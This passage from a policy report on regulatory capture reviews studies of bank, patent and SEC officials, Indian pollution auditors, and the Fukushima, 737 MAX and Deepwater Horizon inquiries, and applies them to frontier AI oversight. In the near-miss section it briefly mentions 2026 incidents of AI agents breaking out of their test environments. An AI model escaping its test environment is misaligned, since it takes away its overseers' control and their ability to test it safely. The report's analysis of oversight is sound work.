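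Its assumptions also limit what it can show about real agencies. The researchers chose the payoffs, and each player represented a whole class of people or organisations with one decision to make. Under the same rules, the level of trust also depended on which language model played the game. That difference comes from the models themselves, and real officials might differ from all of them.

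## Measured studies of regulators and auditors in other industries

An agency that approves nine applications in ten may be lax, or it may receive good applications. To measure leniency, researchers need some idea of what a stricter official would have done in the same case. This is harder when firms can choose who supervises them. In 2007 the US mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision after one of its previous supervisors began examining its property appraisals more closely and another criticised a risky type of mortgage. If Countrywide's ratings had then improved, an outsider could not have told whether the new supervisor was more lenient or the lender was sounder. The most informative studies use cases where chance or a fixed timetable decided who checked whom.

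### Two supervisors taking turns

A US bank with a state charter answers to its state's banking department and to a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Since the mid-1990s, these supervisors have mostly taken turns examining the banks, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013; journal version 2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues used this rotation to compare how state and federal supervisors treated the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concern), and a poor rating can raise what the bank pays for deposit insurance.

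Federal examiners issued 62% of the downgrades, though each supervisor would have issued about half if the two were equally strict. They also issued 69% of the more serious downgrades, which took a bank to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners issued 55% of the upgrades, so the average rating fell after a federal visit and partly recovered after a state one. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners probably have the most discretion.

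This could mean that the federal examiners were too harsh or that the state examiners were too soft. When it was the federal examiners' turn, banks held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits, but their lending did not grow more slowly. The gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed and where banks had repaid less of the government's rescue money from the financial crisis. For an individual bank, a gap in past ratings one standard deviation wider was associated with a 40% higher chance of later severe distress.

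These patterns suggest that state leniency delayed repairs, though Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is not proof. The study also provides little evidence about the banks where leniency might do the most harm, because a bank leaves the rotation once its rating is worse than 2, and Federal Reserve member banks with $10 billion or more in assets never enter it.

The start of the rotation provides a separate test of shared oversight. Before it, state and federal supervisors both oversaw these banks in every period. Agarwal and colleagues compared the banks' ratings in the two years before and after the change with those of similar banks whose supervision stayed the same. Once the supervisors began to alternate, the state-chartered banks received better ratings and reported fewer bad loans. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that supervision became more lenient, because the stricter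 supervisor now had control only half the time. They assume that the stricter view had prevailed while both were present. This is plausible, but they could not observe it directly.

### Why some officials are softer than others

The gap between state and federal examiners varied widely from state to state, and Agarwal and colleagues used this variation to test several explanations. The local economy mattered most. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, its examiners were about 50% more lenient relative to federal ones. They may have wanted to protect local jobs and lending when the economy was weak. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, that would be capture only if the banks had brought it about.

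Examiners' skill also mattered. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had a larger share of examiners with over five years' experience, gave banks ratings closer to those of the federal supervisors. The number of examiners per bank and the budget relative to the banks' assets made no measurable difference.

Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that corruption explained the leniency. For example, a state's record of convicting officials for corrupt practices did not predict how lenient its examiners were. To test for a revolving door, they collected examiners' CVs from a networking website and calculated the share in each state who later took jobs in finance. That share was lower in lenient states, the opposite of what would be expected if a revolving door explained the leniency.

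Agarwal and colleagues say that this refutes the revolving-door explanation, but the evidence is too weak to establish that. They also use the same share to measure examiners' quality, reasoning that financial firms hire able people. If able examiners are both stricter and more employable, some of them could still favour the banks they hoped to join without changing the overall pattern. A state average does not measure how an individual examiner treated a future employer. The researchers' interpretation also changed, since they had written in a 2012 draft that capture could explain some of the differences between states.

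Their result for large banks is similarly hard to interpret. State examiners were about 30% more lenient towards banks that were one standard deviation larger. State supervisors charge fees in proportion to a bank's assets, while the two federal supervisors charge nothing for examinations, so the states had more to lose from offending a large bank. But large banks also employ more local people, can move to another supervisor more easily and are more complicated to assess.

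Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, studied the attitudes of Australian nursing-home inspectors. They found that capture had three distinct forms: identifying with the industry, sympathising with homes' problems in meeting standards, and lacking toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. Hoping for a future job in the industry predicted the other two forms, but having had one in the past did not.

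An inspector's current hopes therefore mattered more than their career history for two of the three forms, and refusing to hire from the industry would not change those hopes. The study's main weakness is that it measured attitudes. An inspector may sympathise with a struggling home and still record every violation, and Ayres and Braithwaite's model implies that mild sympathy can even help.

### Patent examiners and their future employers

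Patent examiners make so many decisions that researchers can compare how the same examiner treats different firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked over a million US patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The patent office assigns applications almost randomly within narrow technical groups, so an examiner can't easily pick the strongest applications from a favoured firm. The paper's 2024 revision had still not gone through peer review.

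The office granted 63% of the applications in the sample. Examiners who later left for a law firm granted 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more of that firm's applications. This fits Laffont and Tirole's idea that a later job can take the place of a bribe, but it might also have an innocent explanation. An examiner could come to respect a firm that files good applications and then apply to work there.

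Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for patterns that would distinguish between the two explanations. If examiners were trying to keep their job options open, they should also have favoured firms they might have joined but did not. Tabakovic and Wollmann used location as a guide to where examiners wanted to work, and found that examiners granted about 5 percentage points more applications from other firms in the same postal area as their eventual employer.

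Examiners also favoured their future employers more when the job market was strong. They granted these firms about 7 percentage points more applications in years of weak private-sector job growth and 16 points more in years of strong growth. An examiner's admiration for a particular firm would be unlikely to vary with the national economy in this way.

Tabakovic and Wollmann also looked at where examiners had gone to university. Examiners who left the patent office often took jobs near their old universities, and while still at the office they had granted more applications from law firms in those areas. Examiners who stayed showed no such preference. The examiners had chosen their universities before they judged any applications, so their dealings with the firms can't have caused the pattern.

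The favoured patents also seem to have been worse. Later patents cited them 21–27% less often, and citations are a common if imperfect measure of quality. Examiners also asked for less narrowing of patents from firms that later hired them. Examination usually adds about 65 words to a patent's shortest independent claim, the text that defines what the patent covers, and each added qualification tends to reduce its scope. Examiners added roughly 12 to 14 fewer words for future employers. These figures are less reliable than the grant rates, because the claims data contain errors and, as Tabakovic and Wollmann note in an appendix, some of the estimates depend on extreme values.

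This could happen without a secret deal, because examiners might avoid annoying someone they expect to ask for a job. After two years at the office, an examiner typically earned $75,000 to $104,000 (in 2024), while one with a law degree could start at a law firm on as much as $160,000. Tabakovic and Wollmann do not recommend banning such moves, since a ban might discourage talented people from becoming examiners and the prospect of a better job might make examiners work harder.

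### Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, studied the possibility that future jobs encourage harder work. They followed the careers of 336 lawyers who brought 284 civil cases over misleading company accounts for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. If those firms wanted people with influence inside the SEC, ambitious lawyers had a reason to go easy on defendants and cultivate contacts. If the firms wanted expertise, the same lawyers had a reason to win large penalties and show what they could do.

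deHaan and colleagues measured the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the civil case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. Counting victories would have been uninformative because almost all of the cases settled. In cases that involved damages, lawyers who left for private firms had obtained larger damages than their colleagues, but the two groups did not differ on the other two measures.

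The difference was clearer among lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. deHaan and colleagues counted how many times each firm appeared as a defender in their sample. One extra appearance, roughly the step from the middle of the range to the top quarter, was associated with 28% more in damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. The results held when they allowed for education, experience and each lawyer's likelihood of leaving, to address the possibility that the best lawyers were both tougher and more employable.

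However, enforcement was weaker on some measures when SEC lawyers who later joined specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or when the firms they joined had many former SEC staff. Influence may have been worth more relative to expertise in those situations. In a smaller sample, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were no softer or tougher than others.

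The study's largest gap is that it starts after the SEC has decided to sue. A lawyer who wanted to help a future employer's client could do more by letting an investigation lapse, but the SEC does not publish the cases it drops. deHaan and colleagues tried to address this by looking at cases with heavy media coverage, which officials would have found hard to drop, and found no sign of leniency there either. Michael Smallberg of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight said in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC* that his organisation had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation.

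The study also left out the SEC's leaders. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) argue that ordinary staff have little room to trade favours, because they work together closely and several levels of management review their work. Cox and Thomas see a larger risk in how division heads set the agenda. A division head who arrives from industry could steer the agency away from a whole class of cases, and a study of individual lawyers would find nothing unusual.

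Writing in ProMarket, Platt (2021) found that SEC lawyers do not move to the leading firms that sue companies on behalf of shareholders, even though the skills overlap and the work can be extremely lucrative. If private firms hired SEC lawyers only for their expertise, some of those firms would probably compete for them. Platt considers whether cultural capture or the pursuit of private gain explains the pattern. Either explanation could hold even if SEC lawyers are tough in the cases they bring.

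### How both results could be true

Tabakovic and Wollmann compare how an examiner treated different firms, while deHaan and colleagues mainly compare lawyers who left with lawyers who did not. An official can be stricter than their colleagues overall and still go easy on a likely employer.

Suppose two officials each handle 100 cases. The first has no plans to leave and imposes a penalty in 60 of them. The second wants a job at a firm involved in ten of the cases, and penalises that firm in four of them. To build a reputation, the second official works harder on the other 90 cases and imposes a penalty in 63. With 67 penalties in total, the second official looks tougher than the first, despite penalising the favoured firm in only 40% of its cases and everyone else in 70%.

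Patents granted by examiners who later left the patent office received 6–9% more citations than patents granted by their colleagues, even though those they granted to future employers did poorly on this measure. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite a similar result from the private sector, a study by the economist Elisabeth Kempf in which credit analysts who later joined companies they had rated gave those companies somewhat higher ratings but were more accurate overall.

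Patent examiners and SEC lawyers also work differently. A patent examiner usually decides alone, and a busy supervisor approves most decisions with little scrutiny. SEC lawyers mostly work in teams and file public lawsuits, so a favour is harder to arrange and a large penalty is easier to show to a future employer. Those employers also have different interests. A law firm that files patents wants its applications granted, but one that defends companies against the SEC may gain from strict enforcement, because worried companies need more legal help.

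The revolving door should therefore do the most damage where one official can help a particular employer without being noticed, and the least where many people can see the official's work and employers pay for skill. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reviewed the literature and found that whether the revolving door is judged good or bad can depend on the agency.

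### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors can depend on a firm even more directly than officials do, because in many markets the audited firm chooses and pays them. A court ordered this arrangement for heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat in 1996. Each factory hired a private auditor to measure its pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator.

Under the scheme, auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants could buy a report for as little as $200–$300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements. The regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

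Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year randomised trial with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire a private auditor. Half kept the existing system. The other half received four changes together, each of which could have made the reports more honest:

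| Change | Why it might help |
|---|---|
| The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random | A plant cannot replace an auditor who reports bad news |
| A central pool paid a flat fee that covered the real cost of the work | The auditor can afford to take measurements, and has more to lose by cheating |
| An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning | A false reading may come to light |
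| In the second year, pay depended on how well the readings matched those checks | Accuracy earns more |

Duflo and colleagues also sent the independent agency to a random sample of plants that had kept the old audit system. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a very low figure would have attracted attention. With the four changes, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

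Some auditors worked for plants in both halves of the trial. They reported more truthfully about the plants under the new system, which suggests that their honesty depended more on the terms of the job than on their character.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Honest audits probably mattered to these plants because the regulator could punish the plants for what it learned. The same reform might do less where the regulator has no realistic penalty.

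Every plant in the reformed half received all four changes, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. A government cannot learn from it whether central payment would work if plants still chose their auditors, or whether randomly assigning auditors would work without repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that the accuracy payments improved reports in the second year, but this came from a comparison over time rather than random assignment.

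The effect of each change might also depend on the others. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Testing every combination of four changes would take 16 groups of about 30 plants each, probably too few plants per group to detect moderate effects.

Duflo and colleagues describe a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Researchers did not assign the payment method at random, so this is weaker evidence than a trial, but it concerns the effect of payment more specifically.

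### Which findings carry over to frontier AI

An evaluator that a frontier developer selects, pays and can decline to rehire would have the same conflict of interest as the Gujarat auditors. The court's safeguards suggest that qualifications and time limits do little to remove this conflict. Paying AI evaluators from a central pool would end the developer's control over the fee, but the developer could still reward or punish them by giving or withholding access. Even a publicly funded body such as CAISI might soften a report so that a developer keeps consenting to tests.

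Career incentives probably carry over to AI oversight too. Staff who can assess advanced models can often work for the companies that build them. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used CVs to trace the careers of US banking regulators in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, and found that more of them left for the private sector during booms. In the patent data, favouritism was also strongest when private hiring was strong. An oversight body might therefore lose experienced staff during an AI hiring boom, when those who remain have the most reason to please a developer.

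Publishing findings could instead encourage evaluators to be rigorous, as the SEC results suggest. An evaluator named on a rigorous public report can use it to impress employers, whereas one whose findings stay confidential can mainly impress the developer that reads them. Publication would help only if developers, or other employers of AI specialists, value rigour in the people they hire.

Favouritism would be harder to detect in frontier AI oversight than in patent examination. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare an examiner's treatment of likely and unlikely employers because many law firms file patent applications. An official who oversees a handful of AI developers may see all of them as possible employers and be equally lenient with each, so a comparison between developers would show no favouritism.

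The small number of firms also rules out a trial like the one in Gujarat. Suppose a government chose three of six developers at random to receive independently assigned evaluators. There are only 20 ways to choose the three. Even if all three then behaved better than every other developer, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20, and any less clear-cut result would be weaker evidence.

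Comparing evaluators with each other is more promising. Agarwal and colleagues wrote that the ideal experiment would send both supervisors to the same bank at the same time. With AI, two evaluators could test identical copies of a model without seeing each other's results. If one repeatedly reported fewer dangers across many models, that would be a reason to look at its incentives, though it would not show which evaluator was right.

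A more basic obstacle is that frontier AI has no agreed test or limit for most of the dangers that concern regulators. In Gujarat, an independent agency could measure the same pollutant at the same place, usually within a couple of weeks, and compare the reading with a legal limit. Two honest evaluators of an AI model may disagree about whether it can help someone attack a computer network, because one gave it better tools or spent longer looking for a method that worked. If their pay depended on matching a repeat test, they might keep to tests that are easy to reproduce and avoid open-ended searches, which are more likely to reveal an unfamiliar danger.

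Random assignment also needs a pool of evaluators who can do roughly the same job. Gujarat had enough qualified auditors, but few people can assess the most capable AI models, and some of them have worked for the developers or hope to. Excluding everyone with those ties might leave an oversight body with independent staff who miss problems. The bank study gives some support for training as an alternative. States that spent a larger share of their budget on training had stricter examiners, but states with more examiners per bank did not.

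## Accident inquiries in nuclear power, aviation and offshore drilling

Studies of bank and patent examiners compare thousands of decisions, but they seldom show what officials knew or what companies had told them. After a major accident, investigators with legal powers can read emails and question the people involved to try to learn why the regulator missed the danger. A company may have worked to keep the regulator lenient. Or legislators may have given the regulator conflicting tasks, it may have depended on the company's engineers, or the staff who knew of the danger may never have told the staff who could act.

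### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and knocked out most of its electricity supply, and three reactors melted down. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the plant, and the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated it. NISA belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission wrote safety guidelines.

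In July 2012, an independent inquiry set up by Japan's parliament, the Diet, called the Fukushima accident man-made. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and described their relationship as a typical example of regulatory capture. An essay in Edge quotes the inquiry as describing a "reversal of the positions between the regulator and the regulated".

The most direct evidence dated from the early 1990s, when the Nuclear Safety Commission considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power. The commission told the operators they did not need to, then asked them to write the justification. The inquiry obtained proof of this only by using its legal power to demand documents.

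The inquiry also found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant could cut off all its power. NISA knew that TEPCO had taken no precautions but gave it no specific instructions to take any. TEPCO had resisted new safety rules through the electricity companies' trade federation because it feared the rules would interrupt the plant's operation and weaken its position in lawsuits.

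TEPCO's motive and lobbying are the kind of industry action that Carpenter and Moss's test requires. The justification the operators wrote for their own regulator is a clear case of information capture. It is less clear how much the lobbying explains NISA's inaction over the tsunami. NISA answered to a ministry that wanted more nuclear power, and NISA had committed itself to the claim that the plants were safe. An agency in that position might have hesitated even without lobbying.

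The inquiry traced the accident to organisations and systems rather than to any individual's competence, but World Nuclear News, in *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'*, reported that it had blamed Japanese culture instead of any organisation. That reading fits the foreword to the English edition, where the chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote that other Japanese people in the same posts might well have done the same, but not the findings, which name TEPCO, both regulators and the ministry. The difference matters because nobody can reorganise a national culture, whereas Japan was able to replace NISA in 2012 with a regulator outside the economy ministry.

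### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts that a Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed less than five months later, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

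For decades the FAA has appointed people outside the agency to do some of the checks on new aircraft. In 2005 it created a system that let a manufacturer hold this authority as an organisation, and choose and manage the employees who exercised it. Boeing joined in 2009. Boeing paid the "authorized representatives" who decided on the FAA's behalf whether parts of an aircraft met the rules. The FAA could still review any item itself, but it first had to know which items needed a closer look.

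*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) examined how this worked in practice. The committee's staff and the Transportation Department's inspector general traced who held several pieces of information that might have prevented a crash.

| Information | Who had it | Who lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result catastrophic | Boeing, including some authorized representatives | The FAA |
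| In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds | Boeing engineers and FAA flight-test staff | Key FAA certification engineers and the FAA officials who set pilot training |
| A cockpit alert about disagreeing sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft | Boeing, from 2017 | The FAA and the airlines, until after the first crash |
| Without a fix, MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime | The FAA, within weeks of the first crash | The public, until a committee hearing in December 2019 |

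The simulator test and the broken alert show the weakness of delegation. Some of the people whose job was to represent the FAA knew about the test and did not report it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorized representatives who answered had perceived undue pressure. According to AirInsight (2020), the committee also found that Boeing had dismissed or inadequately addressed its own employees' safety concerns about MCAS.

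The 2016 change to MCAS was a different kind of failure, because some FAA staff knew about it. The officials responsible for pilot training did not know how powerful MCAS had become when they let Boeing leave it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing's chief technical pilot, who had asked them to remove it, wrote to a colleague months later that he had unknowingly misled the regulators. He was the only individual criminally charged over the crashes, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

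The FAA already had its estimate of 15 crashes when it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, so a lack of information is less of an excuse for that decision. The agency may have been deferring to Boeing, but it may also have believed that warning pilots about MCAS would keep passengers safe until the fix was ready.

The committee had better evidence of capture in cases where FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. For example, several FAA engineers thought debris from a failing engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables and wanted better protection, but managers accepted Boeing's argument that the design was safe enough. This is evidence of Boeing's influence, but the rudder cables played no part in either crash.

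Congress had also encouraged delegation. In October 2018, weeks before the first crash, it passed a law that directed the FAA to make fuller use of it. The House committee that later investigated Boeing had worked on that law.

Congress then changed course with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a manufacturer picks to act on the FAA's behalf, and assign them advisers from its own staff. Those employees may contact the FAA directly, and the company may not interfere with their work. The FAA may not delegate decisions about a critical new design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond to the feature. Companies that hide safety-critical information can face civil penalties.

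Under the act, manufacturers still employ and pay the people who do the checking. In 2024, an expert panel required by the act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of this work had reduced the chance of retaliation against these employees but had not eliminated it.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil then escaped into the Gulf of Mexico. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the seabed to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's share of the proceeds.

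The Center for Progressive Reform's *Regulatory Blowout* (2010) took the common view that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) was a captured agency, arguing that over several administrations it had come to regard the oil and gas industry as its constituency. Carrigan's *Captured by Disaster* (2014) disagrees, but accepts that the agency looks at first like perhaps the clearest case of capture in recent history. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that MMS employees had accepted trips, parties and event tickets from oil companies, and that two had had sexual relationships with industry contacts.

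However, those employees did not regulate drilling. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* explains that they belonged to a group of about 50 people who accepted oil and gas from companies instead of cash payments. The group was part of the revenue division, based in Colorado. Most of the scientists, engineers and inspectors who oversaw offshore drilling worked in Louisiana.

The drilling side also had scandals. A month after the explosion, the inspector general reported that inspectors at an MMS office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted gifts from the companies they inspected. One had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. These findings weaken Carrigan's argument, though they do not show that such conduct affected oversight of the Deepwater Horizon.

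Carrigan's own explanation begins with the reasons for creating the agency. The US Geological Survey had previously collected the royalties, and an independent panel accused it of losing the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In 1982 Interior Secretary James Watt moved royalty collection to the new MMS, along with all leasing and regulation of offshore drilling. Two agencies had shared the offshore work until then. Congress's auditors and the House Appropriations Committee favoured combining it, and the committee blamed the division for "neglect, duplication, and turf wars".

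The MMS then largely did what elected politicians asked. Every relevant law that Congress passed from 1995 to 2009 mainly encouraged offshore exploration or increased tax collection. One law waived royalties on new deepwater leases in much of the Gulf, although the technology to drill there safely did not yet exist. Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama both supported more drilling, as did a growing share of the public.

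Carrigan also counted the congressional hearings at which MMS staff testified. Offshore regulation was a substantial topic in 22 of them from 1982 to 1995, but from 1996 to 2009 regulation came up in only one, which was mostly about drilling on land. Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office, wrote 34 reports on the agency's revenue collection from 1986 to 2009 but only seven on its offshore management.

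These counts are good evidence that Congress cared more about revenue than safety. But according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), Carrigan also argued that congressional overseers would probably have noticed if revenue collection had been undermining regulation. They could hardly have noticed if they held only one hearing on regulation in 14 years. The counts also don't show why Congress lost interest. If oil companies had lobbied for easier drilling and won over the legislators, Carpenter and Moss's definition could still apply, with Congress rather than the MMS as the captured body. To settle this, someone would have to work out how much the laws resulted from industry lobbying and how much from voters who wanted cheap fuel.

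Former MMS directors also contradicted Carrigan's account. Bob Graham, co-chair of the national commission that investigated the spill, said that three of them had described a conflict in which revenue consistently took priority over safety (E&E News, *Spill panel releases offshore drilling recommendations*, 2011). They knew the agency from the inside, but they also had a reason to blame its structure.

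### Splitting up the offshore regulator

The Obama administration accepted that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had a conflict of interest. The government could collect royalties only if companies produced oil, so officials concerned with revenue or leasing might discourage strict safety rules. In May 2010 Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the MMS to be split into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. The UK and Norway had already separated leasing from safety.

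Carrigan's diagnosis suggested the opposite. Before the spill, some members of Congress wanted to merge the MMS with the office that managed drilling on land to give the revenue staff better data, and none of the bills to redesign or move the agency would have broken it up. After the spill, five of six new bills proposed separating its functions.

The division changed less than its announcement suggested. The revenue staff already worked separately, so they mostly just received a new name. The new leasing and safety bureaus kept the same computer system and the same New Orleans office, where a senior official expected staff to "walk down the hall" to resolve problems. A task force found at least 49 ways the two bureaus depended on each other and tried to preserve those connections.

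Graham and his co-chair, William Reilly, thought the government should have gone further. They objected that the separated divisions still reported to the same senior official, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. Carrigan also considered the reform largely symbolic, but he saw this as an advantage because it let Congress return to the revenue problem once public alarm had faded. His evidence concerns how the staff worked together and does not measure whether inspections or safety improved.

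Other changes after the spill seem more likely to have affected safety. The government required stricter testing of blowout-prevention equipment and made companies adopt safety-management plans that the industry had treated as voluntary. The administration also raised its request for the offshore agency's budget authority by 36%. The national commission had found that the MMS's funding stayed flat through two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling, according to a summary by ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium. Graham said the regulators lacked expertise and were "consistently outmatched". More money and staff could help with that problem whether or not the industry had captured the agency.

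### Telling capture from organisational failure

The three cases suggest that investigators should ask what the regulator knew and what changed its mind. If it never received a warning, they should find out who had the warning and why they withheld it. If it received the warning but backed down after the company objected, capture becomes more plausible. By this standard, the strongest evidence of capture is the justification that Japanese operators wrote for their regulator and the decisions by FAA managers to overrule their engineers. The gifts to revenue officials in Colorado were scandalous, but they are much weaker evidence of capture in drilling safety oversight.

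A conflicting mandate can produce the same leniency without any pressure from a company, and the leniency may persist after the conflict is removed from the law. Until 1996 the FAA had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as keep it safe. Congress removed the first duty after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, but two decades later the House committee found FAA managers siding with Boeing against their own specialists.

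Relying on a company's engineers has a similar effect. The regulator gains people who know the machine well, but its own staff see less of the design and may gradually lose the ability to ask the right questions.

Separating safety from revenue or promotion removes one source of pressure, but any split between regulators can keep information from the people who need it. At the MMS, the revenue division worked so independently that it struggled to get production data from its colleagues. Carrigan's later book, *Structured to Fail?*, argues that an agency with competing missions can sometimes do better than several separate ones. Legislators would therefore need to decide which conflicts are serious enough to justify separation, and require the separated offices to share what they know about dangers.

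Frontier AI has many of the same conditions. CAISI's parent department exists to promote American business, and developers' own employees perform most of the tests on their models. The 737 MAX case suggests that any AI rule that lets a developer's employees certify its models should also give those employees a direct line to the regulator and protect them when they use it.

### What inquiries can prove

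An accident makes earlier warnings look clearer than they were. Officials may have received dozens of other warnings about accidents that never happened, and investigators have little reason to collect those. Documents from before the accident help because they were written without hindsight. In 2008 TEPCO, the operator of Fukushima Daiichi, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, far above what the plant could withstand. But TEPCO's managers doubted the forecast behind the calculation and asked for more study.

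Acting on a justified warning might still not have prevented the accident. The Diet inquiry considered the accident preventable, but in 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable to evacuees. The majority reasoned that if the government had ordered TEPCO to build defences based on the forecast, the tsunami would probably still have flooded the plant, because it was much larger than forecast and came from a different direction. One judge dissented. The ruling doesn't show that NISA was sufficiently independent of TEPCO, but it gives reason to doubt that a stricter regulator would have prevented the meltdowns.

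Studying only failures can also mislead, because regulators without accidents may have the same ties to industry. Suppose 160 of 200 safety regulators have close ties to the firms they oversee, and ten of the 200 experience a major accident. On average, about eight of those ten would have close ties if the ties made no difference to the risk, and about nine if the ties doubled it. Someone who read all ten inquiries would find close ties in most of them either way, and could not tell whether the ties were dangerous.

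A comparison with regulators that avoided accidents would be more informative, but inquiries seldom make one. Fukushima allows a partial comparison. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the earthquake and had the same regulator, but a different company had built it on higher ground, and its reactors shut down safely. NISA's weakness left safety dependent on each company's own caution, but it did not make a meltdown inevitable. The FAA had delegated certification work for decades before the 737 MAX crashes, while flying became much safer. The crashes show that delegation can hide a danger, but not that aircraft would have been safer if the FAA had tried to do all the work itself.

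A long record without a disaster is also weak evidence that a regulator is sound. From 1975 to 2009, companies drilling in US federal waters spilled about 121,000 barrels of oil. Less than three weeks before the Deepwater Horizon exploded, President Obama said that modern rigs generally did not cause spills. The accident released about 40 times as much oil in three months as the whole industry had spilled in those 35 years.

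The people who set up an inquiry also influence what it finds. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* notes that Democratic staff wrote the House report on the 737 MAX. Their committee had a reason to focus on Boeing and the FAA rather than on Congress's own support for delegation. Staffing matters too, since an inquiry that assigns more people to engineering than to regulation will probably learn more about engineering. The Japanese government's separate inquiry into Fukushima (ICANPS) discussed creating a team to examine legal regulation but decided that its three existing teams were covering the necessary issues.

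Investigators can avoid some of these problems by studying near misses. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers in the United States have been able to report safety problems confidentially to a system that NASA runs for the FAA. These reports are not a random sample, but they include many cases in which somebody noticed the danger in time. A similar system for frontier AI could collect cases such as the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, along with attempts that safeguards stopped. Investigators could then compare what the developer, its evaluators and the government each knew when a safeguard held and when it failed.

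## Interviews, documents and spending records on AI companies' influence

The inquiries into Fukushima and the 737 MAX could make companies and regulators hand over internal documents. Researchers who study AI companies' influence on policy rarely have that power, so they interview people close to the process, read the news, and search lobbying records and public consultations. These sources show a good deal about what companies want and how they ask for it, but much less about whether officials would have decided differently if the companies hadn't asked.

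### What policy experts said in 2024

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 people in January and February 2024: one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people from US advocacy groups, think tanks and funders, and four policy specialists in the EU and the UK. They found them through employers, published lists of experts, web searches and personal referrals. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. This prevented the companies from playing down their influence in the interviews, but it also excluded the people who know most about that influence.

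The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy, and asked which ones mattered most in AI. Six came up most often:

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What the experts described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose the United States a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
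| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs, or working with researchers who lack computing power of their own |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data while publicising good uses of AI |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials deferring to engineers, or wanting to be seen with a famous chief executive |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

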